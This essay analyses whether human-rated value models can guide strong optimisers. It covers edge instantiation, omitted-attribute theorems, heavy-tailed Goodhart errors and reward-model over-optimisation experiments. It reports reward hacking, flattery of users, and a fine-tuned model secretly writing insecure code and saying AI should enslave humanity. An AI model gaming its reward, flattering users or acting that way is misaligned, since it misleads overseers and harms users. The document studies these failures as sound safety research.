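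Rating more random futures would quickly expose this error, but it helps much less if the disaster requires more changes. If it requires 20 particular changes, only about one random future in a million contains them all, and a million random ratings have a 39 per cent chance of missing every such future. If it requires 30, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent.

Small errors can also be a problem if they occur everywhere. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) describes a case with finitely many options and noiseless answers. The true value of every option is within ε of a weighted sum of d features. The agent knows the features and ε, but has to find the weights and a nearly optimal option. In the worst case, finding an option within a small multiple of ε of the best requires trying essentially all of the options, as *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits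 and in RL* (2019) explains. The same paper shows that trying only a few well-chosen options is always enough to get within a fixed multiple of ε√d of the best.

If an additive model of the running example were never wrong by more than one point out of 100, ε√d would be about 17 points. People could then use fairly few queries to guarantee a future within some multiple of 17 points of the best. Depending on the multiple, this could allow a serious loss or guarantee nothing, even though the additive model was nearly right about everything.

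Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the truth, but then people have to answer more questions. Allowing for interactions among four features instead of two raises the number of ratings from 45,151 to about 335 million, and still leaves out a disaster that depends on five features interacting. As a compromise, a prior can favour simple functions without excluding complicated ones, which lets a system learn about an exception once somebody has judged a future where it shows up. Until then the system treats the exception as improbable, and more ratings of ordinary futures will do little to change that.

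## How optimisation selects options that were misjudged or never judged

The argument's third premise, that a strong optimiser selects options with extreme scores, is true almost by definition. But it is alarming only if those options tend to be bad or if the value model's worst errors are about them.

### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. The plan with the most smiles scores highest, and the most smiles fit into the available space when each one is as small as possible. Picking at random among the things that count as smiles might well produce a few ordinary ones, but maximising the number rules them out.

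In Yudkowsky's other example, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. Yudkowsky tries several repairs. If the owner forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. If the score is 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, the machine can still raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. If the machine accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a plan that floods the workshop still qualifies, and the machine may choose it because another part of its planning, such as a step that saves disk space, happens to favour it.

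Forbidding a bad plan doesn't help if the next-highest-scoring plan is also bad. A repair works only if it removes every bad plan that scores above the best acceptable one. A general rule can remove many at once, but the 50-kilogram limit was a general rule and still failed, because it restricted what the machine moved and not what happened as a result.

The scores in these thought experiments depend on a single quantity. A value model fitted to ratings of whole futures need not be so crude, and if its errors are small and separate, it can find extreme options that are very good. In the running example, suppose each of the 300 features adds one point if it is favourable and subtracts one if it is not. The best of a million random lists would be worth about 84 points. The best possible list is worth 300, which is far outside the range that people have rated, but it is exactly what they want.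 If the value model has the wrong sign for five of the features, the search returns a list worth 290.

### Features that the score leaves out

According to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a system that maximises some variables tends to push other, unconstrained variables to extreme values. Making people as safe as possible, for instance, would leave them with no freedom. This happens only when there is a trade-off between the two sets of variables. If a value model ignored whether people can change their rulers, and this made no difference to anything else, the search would not favour keeping or removing that power. It would favour removing it only if doing so raised the score.

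Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. A system maximises a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute outside the score must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise the score.

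One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four levels, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 for each, which gives a utility of 20. If the system optimises a score that counts only revenue and engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, which gives a utility of about 14.1. If the website had started with 1 for each of the first two and 7 for each of the others, optimising the score would have reduced utility from 16 to about 14.1.

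In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system eventually pushes utility below any level we choose, provided that some attribute outside the score can fall far enough. This holds for every such score exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns ensure this condition under some technical assumptions. The proof starts from the state with the highest score among those that reach the chosen level. From there, the system can still sacrifice an attribute outside the score to increase one inside it, so the highest scores belong to states below the chosen level.

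The proof is sound, but unlimited losses require attributes that can fall without limit and keep freeing up resources as they fall. In the website example, negative levels also use up resources, so the losses stop once an attribute reaches zero. A limited loss can still be catastrophic, as it would be if the number of people alive fell to its minimum of zero.

A more important limitation is that the theorem covers only attributes that the score omits completely. People who rate whole futures can respond to all 300 features, so the fitted model can include all of them, even if it gets some weights wrong. The theorem also assumes that the system is free to change the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system has to leave them as they are, a suitable score gives the right answer every time, although they acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown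 set of attributes.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* has a milder result about omitted features. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, but the evaluation measures only some of them. Because the agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goals, it puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want. This follows from the assumptions, but it shows only that the agent falls short of the best division of effort. An agent with more effort to spend could still improve every dimension, including the unmeasured ones. The result therefore concerns the best-option version described earlier, not safety.

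The same paper claims that the distortion gets steadily worse as agents acquire more tools, because the measured share of dimensions shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a smaller measured share always means more distortion, which the earlier result doesn't establish. In one counterexample, all dimensions are equally important, quality is proportional to the square root of effort, and the agent gives the evaluation nine times as much weight as the designer's goals. If the evaluation measures 10 per cent of the dimensions, the agent loses 42 per cent of the attainable quality. If it measures 0.1 per cent, the loss is about 4 per cent, because nearly all the dimensions are unmeasured and the agent treats them alike. But if the agent cared only about the evaluation, the loss would approach 100 per cent as the measured share shrank.

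The paper also treats any single overall score as measuring just one dimension. By this standard, even the designer's true objective would be a very poor evaluation of itself, because it is also a single number. A single score can be adequate if it depends on all the dimensions in the right way.

### What random errors cost

Now suppose that the value model leaves nothing out but makes random errors. The true value v of each option comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score s is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. An option's expected true value is then

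E[v | s] = s × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²),

where σᵥ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the values and the errors. Since both are 1, the expected true value is half the score.

The best-scoring of a million such options has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. Half of that score is error, and the option with the highest true value is worth about 4.9. But the selected option is still far better than a typical one and has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being worse than average. Even if the errors had three times the spread of the true values, the selected option would be worth about 1.5.

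Selecting for high scores selects for errors, as Yudkowsky says, but also for true value, so a stronger search makes the outcome better. If all 2³⁰⁰ futures in the running example had values and errors of this kind, the selected future would be worth about 14.

A designer could prevent the disappointment by halving every score. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, each option's score is its expected true value given all the answers people gave. On average, the selected option's true value then equals its score, however hard the system searches. This works only if the expectations come from a correct prior, including correct probabilities for unusual kinds of error.

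### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. If the errors follow this distribution, the largest among a million options is typically about 100. No true value is much above 5, so the highest score almost always goes to an option with a very large error. Its expected true value is about 0.03, hardly better than that of an option picked at random.

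*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that error and true value are independent and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value. As the required score rises, the expected true value of an option that reaches it then returns to the overall average. This happens because an option is much more likely to reach a very high score through a single huge error than through a combination of high value and large error, which is the most likely route when errors are normal. The paper also proves that the expected true value grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit.

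They call the bad case "catastrophic", but how bad it is depends on what an average option is like. If the options are replies a chatbot might have written anyway, an average one is probably harmless. An average arrangement of the world's matter would be much worse. Marklund and colleagues compare their untrained robot, which falls over, with a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained neural network. The second would do all it could to bring about whatever the network happened to score highly, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. Neither robot's behaviour reflects what people want, but only the second is dangerous. So if most options in a space are terrible, a score that is mainly noise can lead to disaster even if it doesn't favour bad options.

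The penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour doesn't rule this out. It is usually based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If Q(x) is the original probability of an option and P(x) is the new one, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

Picking the best of n random options gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand options and 13 for a million. If the scores follow the t-distribution above, about one option in a billion scores over 1,000. Raising the probability of these options to 1 per cent increases the average score by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.15, less than for picking the better of two random options. Choosing still rarer options gives the same gain with a smaller divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a system can achieve any average score with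 an arbitrarily small divergence. It may then incur little penalty while gaining nothing in true value.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had one model score 30,000 random strings and another score both random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of random strings was ambiguous. They then used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring strings. The best scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot had a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ of producing it. If the chatbot gave that string as 1 per cent of its replies, its divergence from its usual output would be 13 and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about the penalty for those two models, but it is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the method could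 examine only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

### Errors that depend on the option

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, more optimisation should keep improving the results, but in experiments the improvement often stops. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, and that whatever makes a score too high may also make the option bad.

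Errors can depend on an option's true value even if they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, options with values between −1 and 1 get noisy scores, while all the others get exactly the right score. The highest scores go to the middling options with the largest positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value of the selected option approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. The correct limit is 1, because a higher value still helps an option to reach the top, but either way stronger selection eventually stops producing gains.

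The outcome can be much worse if some options are both bad and overrated. Take the example with normal errors again, but suppose that one option in 100,000 is an exploit, with a true value of −10 and a score of 10. The results depend on how many options the search examines:

| Options examined | Chance of finding an exploit | Expected true value if there are no exploits | Expected true value with exploits |
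|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3.1 | −5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 3.4 | −10.0 |

The exploits add only 0.0002 to the model's average error, which is about 0.8 without them, so an ordinary test of accuracy would not reveal them. Someone who tried searches of up to 1,000 options would conclude that searching harder is better. A moderate search gives the best results. This agrees with a claim by Marklund and colleagues that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

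The example also shows why repairing one failure at a time may not work. A million options contain about ten exploits, so if the designers forbid the one the search found, the search will return another. At the same rate of one in 100,000, the futures in the running example would include about 2 × 10⁸⁵ exploits. To forbid them all, the designers would have to find something the exploits have in common.

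The assumptions so far about value models allow exploits of this kind but don't imply that they exist. If errors and true values together followed a bell-shaped distribution, a search for high scores could make things worse only if high scores also went with low value among ordinary options. People would soon notice such a model because its predictions would be worse than guesses. For a model that passes ordinary tests to lead to disaster, the relationship between score and value has to break down among options that the tests rarely cover, or the average option has to be terrible already. The argument's fourth premise is therefore a substantial claim that doesn't follow from the fact that value models make errors.

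### When a low average error is enough

Designers usually know something about a model's average error but very little about its errors at the extremes. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies when a low average error guarantees low regret.

Let ε be the average error over the distribution D, and suppose that D gives every option a probability of at least p. The regret can't exceed the error about the selected option plus the error about the best option. Since each of these contributes at least p times its size to the average, the two together can be at most ε/p. Therefore

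regret ≤ ε / p.

With ten equally likely options and an average error of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.01. For any fixed D that gives every option some probability, designers can make the regret as small as they like by making the average error small enough.

But no fixed average error is small enough for every D, because an overrated option can be so rare under D that it hardly affects the average, like the one-in-a-billion option in the earlier example. In the running example, if all futures are equally likely and values range from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of about 5 × 10⁻⁹², which no feasible number of ratings could confirm.

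The guarantee fails in the worst case, but a typical value model may behave differently when a system optimises against it. Researchers have measured this behaviour directly for language models.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation requires a standard of true value that can be applied to many more options than people can judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model as a substitute for people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of replies. They then optimised replies for the proxy's score, either by picking the highest-scoring of n replies or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

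The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Beyond that point, according to the formula, the optimised replies are worse than the originals. The second curve falls more slowly.

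Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, which let them predict the gold score for proxies of different sizes. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score a model reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

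Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this to methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model, perhaps because the comparisons leave the same questions open however a system learns from them.

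When Aouad and colleagues found in 2026 that more comparisons brought slow improvement, they were measuring the peak of such curves. They tested each fitted model on 128 new requests, with 8,192 replies to each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N selection achieved for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain. The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when they added noise that reversed about a third of the answers.

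If all options are available, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by less than 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M, because less optimisation would waste some of the information in the answers and more would risk over-optimisation.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent work, describes an experiment with reward models that reason before giving a score. These were consistently more accurate than simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when a language model was trained against them. In this case, better average accuracy did not carry over to the options that optimisation selected. The survey also reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human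 feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

The errors that language models exploit are often ordinary. People tend to prefer replies that are longer or agree with them, and reward models learn both preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, optimisation then produces padding and flattery, and much of the apparent improvement from some standard training comes from length alone. In a test of twelve models, the larger ones flattered users more, apparently because they were better at inferring what users believed. The errors in these cases depend on the reply, as Kwa and colleagues suspected.

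Wang and colleagues go further and describe the eventual fall in quality as a structural guarantee whenever a system optimises a simplified objective. This is too strong, because in the example with independent normal errors, more optimisation always helps even though the score is imperfect. But the experiments show that actual reward models often differ from that example.

### Extrapolating to stronger optimisers

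A superintelligence would search much harder than any of these systems. Choosing the best of 8,192 replies gives a KL divergence of about 8, compared with 208 for returning the single best of 2³⁰⁰ equally likely futures.

The fitted curves are unreliable over such a distance. Suppose the constants in both of Gao and colleagues' formulas put the peak at a divergence of 9, with a gain of 1. Up to a divergence of 16, the two curves would never differ by more than 0.2, which might be hard to detect in noisy data. At a divergence of 208, the first formula gives a loss of about 13 and the second a loss of about 3. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the gain levels off. Measurements near the peak can show that true value has stopped rising, but they can't show whether it will then fall steeply, fall slowly, level off or do something else.

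A test set can also miss rare exploits. Aouad and colleagues' test set contains about a million replies. If one reply in a hundred million were an exploit, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the test set contained none, and the measured curve would look normal. Best-of-N selection also considers only replies that the language model might have written anyway, whereas Yudkowsky's examples involve plans that nobody would have suggested. The strings that Kwa and colleagues found are closer to those plans, because they scored well above the chatbot's usual output but the chatbot would practically never have written them.

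Real over-optimisation may be worse than these experiments suggest, because the gold judge is itself a reward model. If it shares a mistake with the proxy, such as a preference for confident replies, that mistake counts as true value in the experiment. On the other hand, the proxies in these experiments are much smaller than the judge. The designers of a superintelligence could presumably use a far more capable value model, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that better proxies allow more optimisation before the gold score peaks. It is unknown whether the value model's capability would keep up with the strength of the search.

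## Whether human values generalise smoothly to new kinds of future

Critics who say that human values generalise smoothly think that people's judgements of some futures do much to settle the value of others. But "smoothly" can mean at least three things, and some kinds of smoothness would help much more than others.

*Local smoothness*, the smoothness defined earlier, means that similar futures have similar value. *Simplicity* means that value depends on only a few features, or on many features in a simple way. *Shared extrapolation* means that a system that has seen people's answers about ordinary futures extends them to new kinds of future as people would on reflection. This is a claim about the learner as well as about values.

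If human values are only locally smooth, the number of judgements needed to cover them still grows exponentially with the number of features. Far fewer can be enough if the values are simple, for example if they depend on only a few features. Suppose that only ten of the 300 features in the running example matter, that they can interact in any way, and that nobody knows which ten they are. These ten features have 1,024 possible settings, and each setting appears about 1,000 times among a million random futures. A million exact ratings are therefore enough to work out which features matter and what every setting is worth, so the value model is right about all 2³⁰⁰ futures. But the rated futures have to vary in all ten features, because no number of ratings will show the effect of a feature that never changes.

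With shared extrapolation, a finite budget of ratings could be enough even if values were neither locally smooth nor simple, because the learner would supply whatever the ratings left out. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares human values to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. Phone numbers aren't locally smooth, and no short rule predicts who will answer, but anyone with a copy of the directory can. Shared extrapolation therefore depends on whether AI systems have something like a directory of human values. It is the hardest of the three claims to test, because people would first have to reach a considered view about the new kinds of future.

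### Judging futures and bringing them about

According to *A central AI alignment problem*, one of the main technical difficulties is that capabilities generalise better than alignment. A system's skills may carry over to situations far from its training while its good behaviour does not. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so he expects a system's judgement to stay reliable further from its training than its ability to act.

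Some of Millidge's evidence comes from machine learning. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model, and it works fairly well even though developers put little effort into training it. If 8,192 weights are enough to turn a language model's internal numbers into a useful score, then what people want from a chatbot is simple when expressed in features the language model already has. Millidge adds that people love to discuss their values, so the training text includes plenty of material on them, and that language models judge ethical questions about as well as people do.

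He also points to computer science, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. In ordinary life, he says, most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know what they like long before they can arrange to have it.

Millidge's evidence supports the claim that judging is easier than acting in familiar situations. It doesn't show that this holds at every level of ability, which would mean that a system could judge any future it could bring about. Rules settle whether each step of a proof is valid, however strange the proof looks, but nobody has such rules for strange futures. Children and adults also judge from a narrow range of options, because they can't rearrange the world at will. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have adversarial weak points,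 which a much more capable system could find by optimising directly against it without restraint.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts part of the optimistic case but rejects its conclusion. Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps a system that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere. According to the post, this probably helps less with acting in line with human values. But the post also says that the main obstacle probably isn't AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. A system could understand human values very well and still pursue something else. For value learning to work, the score that the search maximises therefore has to depend on the system's knowledge of those values.

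### Concepts that a system already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why the knowledge might be there in a convenient form. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree". Neural networks trained on images often do have such a label, either a single neuron or a direction in their internal numbers that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*. Most details about a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise drowns them out. A concept that keeps only the information that does have a predictable effect is useful for prediction, so very different systems should all learn it.

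Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained only to predict would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

In that case, people's answers would only have to indicate which of the system's existing concepts to use, rather than teach it what is valuable. If each answer halved the list of candidates, 20 answers could pick one concept out of a million. Covering a space of futures takes far more answers than that.

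Wentworth is less hopeful about the next step. Any data people provide will be an imperfect stand-in for their values, and a system can fit it by modelling their values or by modelling the people who gave the answers, including their mistakes. Suppose people misjudge one ordinary future in 100 in some predictable way. Fifty answers have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such mistake, in which case a model of human values fits them perfectly. A million answers contain about 10,000 mistakes, and a model of the people who gave them fits much better. More answers can therefore lead the system away from the right concept. Wentworth says the data would have to be good enough for the system to learn human values but too poor for it to learn how people produced the answers, and that such data may not exist. He gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and the whole path about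 10 per cent.

In the comments on *Will capabilities generalise more*, one participant argues that feedback alone can't align a strong optimiser, because people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. Another strongly disagrees. Wentworth's estimate falls between the two, but much closer to the pessimistic view.

### Small errors and missing parts

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how accurate an AI system's values need to be. People would probably still differ somewhat in their values after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range. Grace argues that if an AI system's values fell within that range, the result should be no worse on average than letting some other human decide the long-run future.

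That standard is only as reassuring as the prospect of one person having such power. If strong optimisation turns small differences in values into disasters, it should do the same with differences between people. But anyone who thinks most people's considered values would lead to a good future has to accept that some errors are harmless.

Grace also doubts that a learning algorithm would make the kind of error that worries writers on AI risk. She looked at many realistic photographs of nonexistent people, generated by neural networks of the time, and found almost none with an obviously abnormal face, although one was made of neon green goo. A network trained on photographs practically never leaves out the nose, whereas a child drawing a face from memory might.

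The comparison with faces is better evidence that human judgements can cover futures on average than that they can cover the particular future a search selects. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a search returns the option with the highest score. A closer parallel would be searching for the image that a face detector scores as most face-like, and such images can look very odd.

Her main target is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that losing a single component of human values could make the future worthless. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one ideal experience until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of discovery or friendship without discovering anything or having any friends. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He claims only that "more than one possible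 'single blow'" would be this bad, not that every omission would. In *In Praise of Boredom* he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

Grace replies that these examples set a component to zero, which tells us little about smaller errors. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose pleasure and variety compete for resources, and the true value of a future is

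v = pᵃ × (1 − p)¹⁻ᵃ, with a = 0.5,

where p is the share of resources that goes to pleasure and the rest goes to variety. A system that has learned some other value of a will choose p = a.

| Learned value of a | Share left for variety | True value, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate error loses 2 per cent of the value, as Grace would expect, while leaving out variety loses all of it, as Yudkowsky would expect. Their views are compatible, and how much is lost depends on which kind of error a system makes when it learns from people's answers.

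If the futures people judge differ in how much variety they contain, the answers will show that variety matters, and mistakes in those answers will usually produce moderate errors. But if each query describes a single day, even a million ratings contain no information about whether the next day should be different. A value model fitted to them could easily omit boredom, even if nobody involved had forgotten it.

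Yudkowsky's conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes think. He says that the future will be nearly worthless unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals shapes it. The essay shows that leaving out parts of human values can make the future much worse. It doesn't show that value learning must fail, because a value model fitted to human answers does inherit something from human morals.

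### How far learned judgements and traits spread

Recent experiments bear on shared extrapolation, although none of them involves whole futures. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a task that normally had two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which its training data did not include.

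Centaur's results are good evidence that a model can carry patterns of human choice to new tasks. But psychologists could give all of these tasks to ordinary people, and Centaur predicts what people choose, including their mistakes. Shared extrapolation requires a model to match what people would endorse on reflection, in situations nobody has been in.

Other research shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some which said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers.

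The broad effect disappeared in a control experiment where the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that secretly writes bad code, and applied it elsewhere. The effect was uneven, since most answers remained normal.

Reinforcing good behaviour in areas such as health can also reduce deception and reward hacking in tests from other areas, though the reasons are still unclear. Both good and bad behaviour may spread because models represent broad traits internally. Researchers find the representation of a trait such as sycophancy by comparing examples with and without the trait. Qureshi, describing the work of the AI researcher Owain Evans, compares this representation to a dial. If training on a narrow task turned the dial, the model's behaviour would change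 everywhere.

This is encouraging for a finite query budget in one respect, because a few thousand examples can change a model's answers to questions that don't resemble them at all. But the model generalised in a way that nobody would have chosen, and how it generalised depended on why the code was insecure as well as on the code itself. Broad generalisation increases the effect of each judgement, whether or not the model has understood it correctly. Filtering the data may not catch the problem, because Qureshi also reports that unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through data with the visibly bad examples removed.

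### Standards that agree only in familiar cases

Two measures that usually agree can disagree about the most extreme cases. Suppose two measures of a good life follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. Among a million lives, the best by the first measure will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that measure and about 4.4 on the second. The best life by the second measure would score about 4.9 on it, so if this were the only problem, picking by the wrong measure would lose only about 0.5 standard deviations.

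Accounts of well-being that agree today may disagree about new kinds of future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, compares three accounts of well-being: having good experiences, having good experiences along with things like knowledge and friendship, and getting what you want. Today all three recommend much the same things, because money, education and health usually help with all of them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings could produce bliss without knowledge or friendship, or satisfy every preference of beings who feel very little. The three accounts would then recommend completely different futures.

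Moral theories agree about most everyday questions, partly because people reject theories that get those questions wrong. But a theory's everyday answers don't determine what it implies we should do with the whole universe, so theories that agree now may disagree about new kinds of future. The trolley problem is a small-scale example, in which theories that agree about everyday cases give different answers.

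Asking people more questions can help with part of this problem. If they have a settled view about bliss without friendship, a few questions will reveal it. But someone who has only ever known pleasure and friendship together may have no settled view about which matters. An AI that extrapolates the way people do would then have no definite view to match, and asking more questions wouldn't change that.

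A designer can respond by making the system avoid futures on which plausible standards disagree. Suppose a future full of blissful machines scores 100 on one standard and 5 on another, while a future of long, varied and happy human lives scores 80 on both. A system that ranks futures by their lowest score will choose the human lives, giving up 20 points if the first standard is right but avoiding a loss of 75 if the second is. This approach favours the safety version of coverage over the best-option version, and it requires the scores to be on comparable scales. It also protects only against disagreements among the standards someone has thought to include.

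### Narrow targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the conflicts between moral views to argue that most futures fall far short of the best. They value extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. The possible mistakes they list include mistreating digital minds, choosing the wrong population size, allocating the resources of space badly and filling the future with identical lives. Any one of these might lose most of the value, even in a rich and peaceful world where people get what they want.

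A toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* treats value as a product of independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If the 99.9th-percentile future is the best feasible one, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much.

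A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to learn, though. If each of the 300 features multiplied value by a fixed positive number, 301 exact ratings would determine the whole function, as in the additive case, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Good futures would be rare among random ones, but a search using the function would find them easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the size of the target by how likely people are to hit it without seriously aiming for the best outcome, and they accept that people who did aim for it might succeed.

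In the product model, omitting one factor can greatly reduce a future's value. If a search maximised four of the five factors and left the fifth to chance, the result would be worth 0.5 on average, which is better than almost any random future. But if the fifth factor competed with the others for resources, the search would push it towards zero, and the future's value would fall towards zero too.

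Some views they discuss are sensitive to far smaller differences. One bounds the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things separately. On this view, using even one part in 10²² of a vast civilisation's resources for bad things could prevent the future from being mostly great. Value then changes too steeply to be locally smooth with a small L, but the rule behind it is simple enough to state in a sentence.

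Most of these losses concern the best-option version of coverage. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Few people would call that a catastrophe. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* likewise cautions that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. But *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the toy model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, leave out futures that are worse than nothing, which matter most for safety.

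### A veto that ordinary ratings cannot reveal

Yudkowsky's example of discoveries that nobody is conscious to enjoy makes a good test of all three kinds of smoothness. In the running example, let one of the 300 features be "nobody is conscious", and suppose that it acts as a *veto*, reducing the value of any future to zero. If c is 1 when nobody is conscious and 0 otherwise, then

v(x) = (1 − c) × u(x),

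where u(x) is the value that the other 299 features would give the future. Local smoothness fails, as it did for the feature that records whether any people exist. Simplicity survives, because the veto adds only one short rule to whatever u is.

Suppose people rate a million ordinary futures, all of which contain conscious beings. Since c is 0 every time, the ratings are the same as they would be without the veto. By Bayes' rule, a system that began with a 1 per cent probability that the veto exists will still give it 1 per cent after a million or a billion such ratings.

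How a fitted value model treats such a feature depends on the fitting method. A simple additive model with a standard penalty on large weights gives it a weight of zero, and so ignores it. The search may then choose a future without consciousness, because conscious beings use resources that could raise the score in other ways.

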